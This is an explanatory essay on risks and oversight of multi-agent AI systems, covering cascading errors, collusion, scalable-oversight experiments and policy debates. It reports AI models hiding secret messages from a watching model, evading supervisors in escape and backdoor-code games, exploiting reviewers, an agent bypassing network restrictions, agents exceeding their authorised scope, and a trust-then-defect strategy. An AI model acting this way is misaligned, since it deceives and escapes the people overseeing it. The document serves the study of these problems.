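One danger is a cascading error, in which an agent makes a mistake and the next agent accepts it as fact. Suppose a catalogue agent records the price of a 25-litre drum as the price of a one-litre bottle. A budgeting agent uses the figure to forecast next year's spending, and a third agent cancels the cleaning contract because the forecast looks too high. The last two agents did their own work correctly, so their logs show nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues cite a study of planner, executor and critic agents working together, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction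 of earlier errors.

Reid and colleagues also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but a false entry in a place other agents trust can still mislead all of them.

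Asking several agents to vote is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose three models each make the wrong choice in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If they always made the same errors, voting would leave the rate at 10%. Real models are somewhere in between. A study of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

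### Collusion and runaway prices

Agents can also cooperate when people want them to compete. In 2017, German petrol stations began adopting software that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Reid and colleagues cite the same researchers but give a figure of about 36% for places with two or three stations, perhaps from a later version of the study. The programs could not communicate with one another. Each apparently learned that undercutting a rival led the rival to cut its price too, so a station's own log would contain only sensible responses to the market.

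The pricing software was older and not built on language models, but language models have colluded on prices in simulations. They can also hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond's team describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do so unprompted. All three models are now old, and the trend suggests that current ones would do better.

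To detect collusion, someone has to compare the behaviour of many agents at once. A marketplace could look for sellers whose prices rise together, and a program could paraphrase messages between agents, which destroys many hidden signals. Sellers have little reason to pay for these measures because they profit from collusion at their customers' expense, so the marketplace or a regulator would have to require them.

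Agents can cause trouble together without cooperating. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to about $24 million. One charged roughly 1.27 times its rival's price, and the other charged slightly less than its rival. Either rule might have worked against a human seller, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, enough to take a $100 book past $24 million in little more than 50 rounds. A maximum price in either program would have stopped this, which is a good reason to give each agent simple limits even when nobody can predict how the group will behave.

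### Responsibility spread across sub-agents

Suppose the supply agent creates a sub-agent for each of the firm's four departments, and each sub-agent may spend up to £1,000 on an order. All four notice that floor cleaner is running low in the shared cupboard, and each orders £900 worth. The firm has spent £3,600 on floor cleaner, though no sub-agent broke a rule or placed an unreasonable order.

This loss had no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of steps. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and better logs can't resolve it. It differs from cases where investigators can't find the cause because the record is incomplete, or because the decisive step is hard to pick out in a complete record. A shared running total would have prevented this particular loss, but only if someone had thought to keep one.

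The firm can still decide in advance who answers for the whole system. If the office manager is responsible for the supply agent and everything it creates, nobody needs to decide which sub-agent was at fault before asking her to fix the problem. Assigning responsibility this way is harder when the sub-agents belong to different companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and argue that the EU AI Act's requirement that providers disclose information to one another doesn't solve it.

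### Protocols and enforceable commitments

Shared protocols can prevent many misunderstandings between agents. If an order form has a required field for container size, an agent has to find out what a "unit" of floor cleaner is before it can order 40 of them. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may still interpret the same field differently. A "deadline" might be the day an order leaves the warehouse or the day it arrives, so companies have to agree on definitions as well as a format.

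Protocols are less useful when agents understand each other perfectly but have conflicting goals. Suppose ten firms' agents share a free price database that crashes if it gets more than 10,000 requests a day. Each firm gains by making more than its share of 1,000 requests, but if they all do, nobody gets any prices. An agent that holds back while the others overuse the database just loses its share. In a set of simulations called GovSim, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although they could have sustained it.

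A commitment can change this. Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as a way of binding oneself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly. It is credible if others believe that the party will keep to it. The ten firms could each pay a deposit, which they lose if their agent takes too many requests. If overuse is worth g to a firm and the database detects it with probability p, a deposit d discourages overuse when

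p × d > g.

If overuse is worth £30 and the database catches half of it, the deposit has to be more than £60. Because the firm would lose the deposit, it then has a reason to configure its agent properly.

Binding commitments can also do harm. Petrol stations could use deposits to punish any station that lowered its prices, and an extortionist could use a binding commitment to make a threat believable. Mistaken commitments are dangerous too, because if an agent can irrevocably bind the firm to a ten-year lease, switching off the agent doesn't undo the lease. A sensible system would therefore cap what agents can commit and give people time to cancel before a deal becomes final.

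A marketplace could require such arrangements of everyone who trades there. No one has that authority on the open internet, where agents without lasting IDs can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Hammond and colleagues also caution that much of the research on commitments between AI systems is still theoretical.

### Supervising an agent that knows more

A supervisor who lacks time can slow the agent down, but one who lacks skill may need other help. The office manager can check an order for toner, but she probably can't check a security patch that an agent has written for the purchasing system, even if she has all week. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising a system that may be better at the task than its supervisor.

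Early results were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people discuss difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Evidently they could use its knowledge without accepting everything it said.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that tries to escape supervision. They tested many pairings and gave each model separate Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for the two roles. A Guard with rating E_G then beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

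p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins one game in 11. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would work. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, until the chain reaches the target. The last column below gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds when the target is 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability.

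| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, while debaters stayed about the same | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of villagers | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
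| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Guards improved, while escapees stayed about the same | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. None of the four results at this gap is therefore very reassuring, and Engels and colleagues found that success generally fell further as the gap widened.

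The code game was less alarming in that stronger attackers' working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. Stronger attackers won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work.

Adding supervisors to the chain makes each gap smaller, but every link has to hold. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, and a Guard has an advantage of a rating points over a Houdini of the same general ability. With n links, the paper's model gives a chance of success of

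[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |

Adding layers of supervising models helps only when the task makes supervision easier than evasion, and even then more layers soon stop helping. Otherwise, extra layers make supervision worse. A firm may therefore gain more by making work easy to check, for instance by having an agent submit small changes with tests, than by adding another layer.

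These percentages are not forecasts for real agents. The researchers used prompts to make the models deceptive, assumed that the links in the chain were independent, and let a model acting as narrator decide the outcome of the escape game. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. The results are better evidence that the success of oversight depends heavily on the task than of how often oversight will fail.

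Later findings on human supervisors are also mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. The oversight methods had no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers helped in one study when the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was incorrect. The researchers also re-examined data from more optimistic work and concluded that people had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models learn more.

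Debate has worked better under some conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, and 88% after following a debate between two models that had read the story. A program verified the debaters' quotations from the story, so people could rely on some facts without trusting either side.

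Another approach is to make the agent more cautious when its supervisor is weak. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for conservative behaviour with conformal techniques, which typically use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. It offers formal guarantees for agents that take many steps in a row. Such guarantees usually depend on assumptions about how new cases relate to old ones, so they may not hold when an agent meets a situation unlike any in its record.

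### When machines supervise machines

If the manager can't judge the agent's security patch, she can ask another model to review it. But she can't judge the reviewer's work either, so she might want a third model to check the second. Adding models doesn't end this regress if she has no better reason to trust the last one than the first.

A chain of models checking other models ends when some check does not depend on trusting another model. A bank can refuse payments above a limit whatever the models recommend, and a warehouse worker can count the boxes. For software, a program can run tests or check a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires. These checks cover only part of the work, but a person can understand what each one establishes.

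People can also test a supervising model by planting faults in the work it reviews, as they would test a human reviewer. The manager could pay a security specialist to prepare flawed patches, so she wouldn't need to understand every patch herself. But realistic faults become harder to create when agents can make mistakes that no person would think of.

The supervising model should differ from the agent, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same problems. A less capable model that people understand well may be a better reviewer than a newer one. Developers also have to avoid rewarding agents in training for getting the reviewer's approval, since an agent can learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses instead of doing better work.

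Reviewers currently get some help from the reasoning that agents write as they work. Reid and colleagues consider it fortunate that this reasoning is in human language, and warn that training for efficiency could make it less readable. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its newest model is harder to monitor. Keeping the reasoning readable may reduce a model's performance, so each company has a reason to leave that to its competitors.

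Some decisions cannot be independently checked in time. If an agent recommends a ten-year partnership with one supplier, the firm may not know for years whether the advice was good. The firm can ask for arguments on both sides and limit how much it stakes, but it also has to decide whether to let an agent make such a choice at all.

### No fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face give the most restrictive answer in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), published the year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company. They argue that risks to people grow as they hand over control, and they would rule out systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. Agents can be useful with less autonomy than that. People would always keep the power to constrain and override an agent, even when its judgement seemed better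 than theirs.

This rule has the advantage that nobody has to prove first that a particular agent is dangerous. It also protects against situations designers did not foresee, where a person's common sense may be the last defence.

Autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. An agent that can write any code inside a sealed computer may be harmless. An agent that needs a person's approval for each bank transfer may still lose a firm a lot of money if that person approves dangerous requests, as most people did in Anthropic's experiment. Keeping a person in charge protects others only if that person can detect a bad action and stop it.

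### More autonomy as evidence accumulates

A firm could instead treat an agent like an apprentice. The supply agent would first draft orders, then place small ones, and later handle larger contracts if its record was good. Reid and colleagues raise this as one way to assess general-purpose agents, whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. It would let people hand over only the decisions that agents have shown they make well.

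Gathering evidence about rare disasters takes much longer than gathering evidence about common mistakes. If an agent makes n independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. A clean record over 1,000 orders therefore suggests a rate below 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the agent would need 300,000 clean orders, which would take a firm about 60 years at 20 orders a working day.

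A thousand firms could collect the same number in 15 working days if they pooled their records. But pooling works only if the firms use the same agent for similar tasks, and a new model or tool makes much of the old record less informative. A record of small purchases is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones. Reid and colleagues describe a strategy in which an agent builds up trust and then breaks an agreement when the stakes are highest. They add that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be held accountable for what it does.

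This approach seems right for frequent, reversible actions. For rare, irreversible ones, a good record is not enough, and the firm also needs hard limits or human approval.

### Slower development and the 2026 pauses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should control how fast they advance. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

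The case for slower progress is that controls take time to build. Suppose a new system for tracing agents takes a year to design and install, while the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months. By the time the system is ready, agents can complete tasks eight times as long as at the start. If the doubling time were eight months, the tasks would be less than three times as long. Slower progress would also give supervisors more time to find out how one generation of agents fails before the next arrives.

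Both companies had already stopped some work that summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

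OpenAI began a broader pause in September after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite network restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

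These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work when they find a specific problem. They are weaker evidence that a company would wait long enough to write standards and train inspectors while its rivals carried on. A slowdown that covers only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead, and a coordinated one could protect today's largest companies from competition. Slowing the training of new models also does nothing about the agents already in use, and the extra time helps only if people use it to improve controls.

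### Ordinary institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that such special measures are needed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. A new model can appear overnight, but hospitals, banks and governments adopt it much more slowly, partly because they have to make it safe and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human jobs to consist of specifying, monitoring and controlling AI. Familiar tools such as audits, fail-safes and limited access would develop alongside AI. Because an uncontrollable agent is a bad product, businesses would have commercial reasons to use these tools.

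Much of the evidence on controls fits this view. Least privilege, circuit breakers and insurance are ordinary tools, and many firms still check their agents' work. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, so their plan does not depend on predicting every danger.

However, slow adoption does not protect people from agents that developers are still testing. Services Australia had not adopted the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal. Institutions can also be slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first of its main duties for high-risk systems will apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check systems only periodically lack the means to oversee agents that act continuously, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise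 they need.

### Losing influence to obedient agents

All these approaches mainly try to prevent agents from doing things people don't want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could remain even if they succeeded. It argues that people influence economies, governments and cultures partly because these systems need them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and artists need audiences and collaborators. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve people, even if no agent ever disobeys.

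Suppose a government collects most of its revenue from highly automated companies and uses agents to run its offices. Citizens can still vote, but strikes and tax revolts lose much of their force, and officials who might have refused an unjust order are no longer there. Companies could use their wealth to influence the rules, which might encourage further automation. An oversight layer would approve every step, because each agent would be doing what its principal asked.

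On this view, people should keep some decisions even when an agent would make them well, because making those decisions gives people power. Examples could include deciding court cases, setting public budgets and choosing what news to publish. Reviewing agents' actions one by one can't reveal whether people are losing power, so governments would have to watch broader signs, such as the share of income that goes to workers or how often people successfully challenge official decisions.

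The argument depends on people failing to use the power they still have. Voters could tax automated companies and share the proceeds, and obedient agents could help citizens understand laws, organise and detect abuses. Pensioners retain political influence in many countries even though employers don't need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on many other people, but that dependence has not yet largely disappeared in any country, so the effect of losing it is untested.

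### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements, but people could accept the same facts and still make different choices.

| View | A factual question that matters to it | A value judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous agents | Does danger grow with autonomy itself, or mainly with what an agent can change? | People should keep the power to override machines, even at some cost |
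| Autonomy based on evidence | Does a good record predict behaviour when the stakes are higher? | An agent that does a job well enough may have it |
| Slower development | Can rivals be held to a slower pace, and would controls improve in the time gained? | Avoiding severe harm justifies delaying benefits |
| Ordinary institutions | Will adoption be slow enough for laws and working practices to adjust? | New restrictions need strong evidence of danger |
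| Gradual disempowerment | Do institutions still serve people whose work they no longer need? | Having a say matters, as well as living comfortably |

Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about facts. If serious incidents stayed rare while agents became much more capable, the case for slowing down would weaken. If agents often caused harm before institutions had time to respond, the comparison with electricity would be less convincing.

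Such evidence would not settle other disagreements, because people could agree on every measurement of an agent's performance and still disagree about who should decide. Suppose a city could prove that an agent allocated public housing faster and more fairly than its officials. Someone who cares mainly about results would let the agent decide. Someone else might insist on an official who could explain the decision to a rejected family and be voted out of office.
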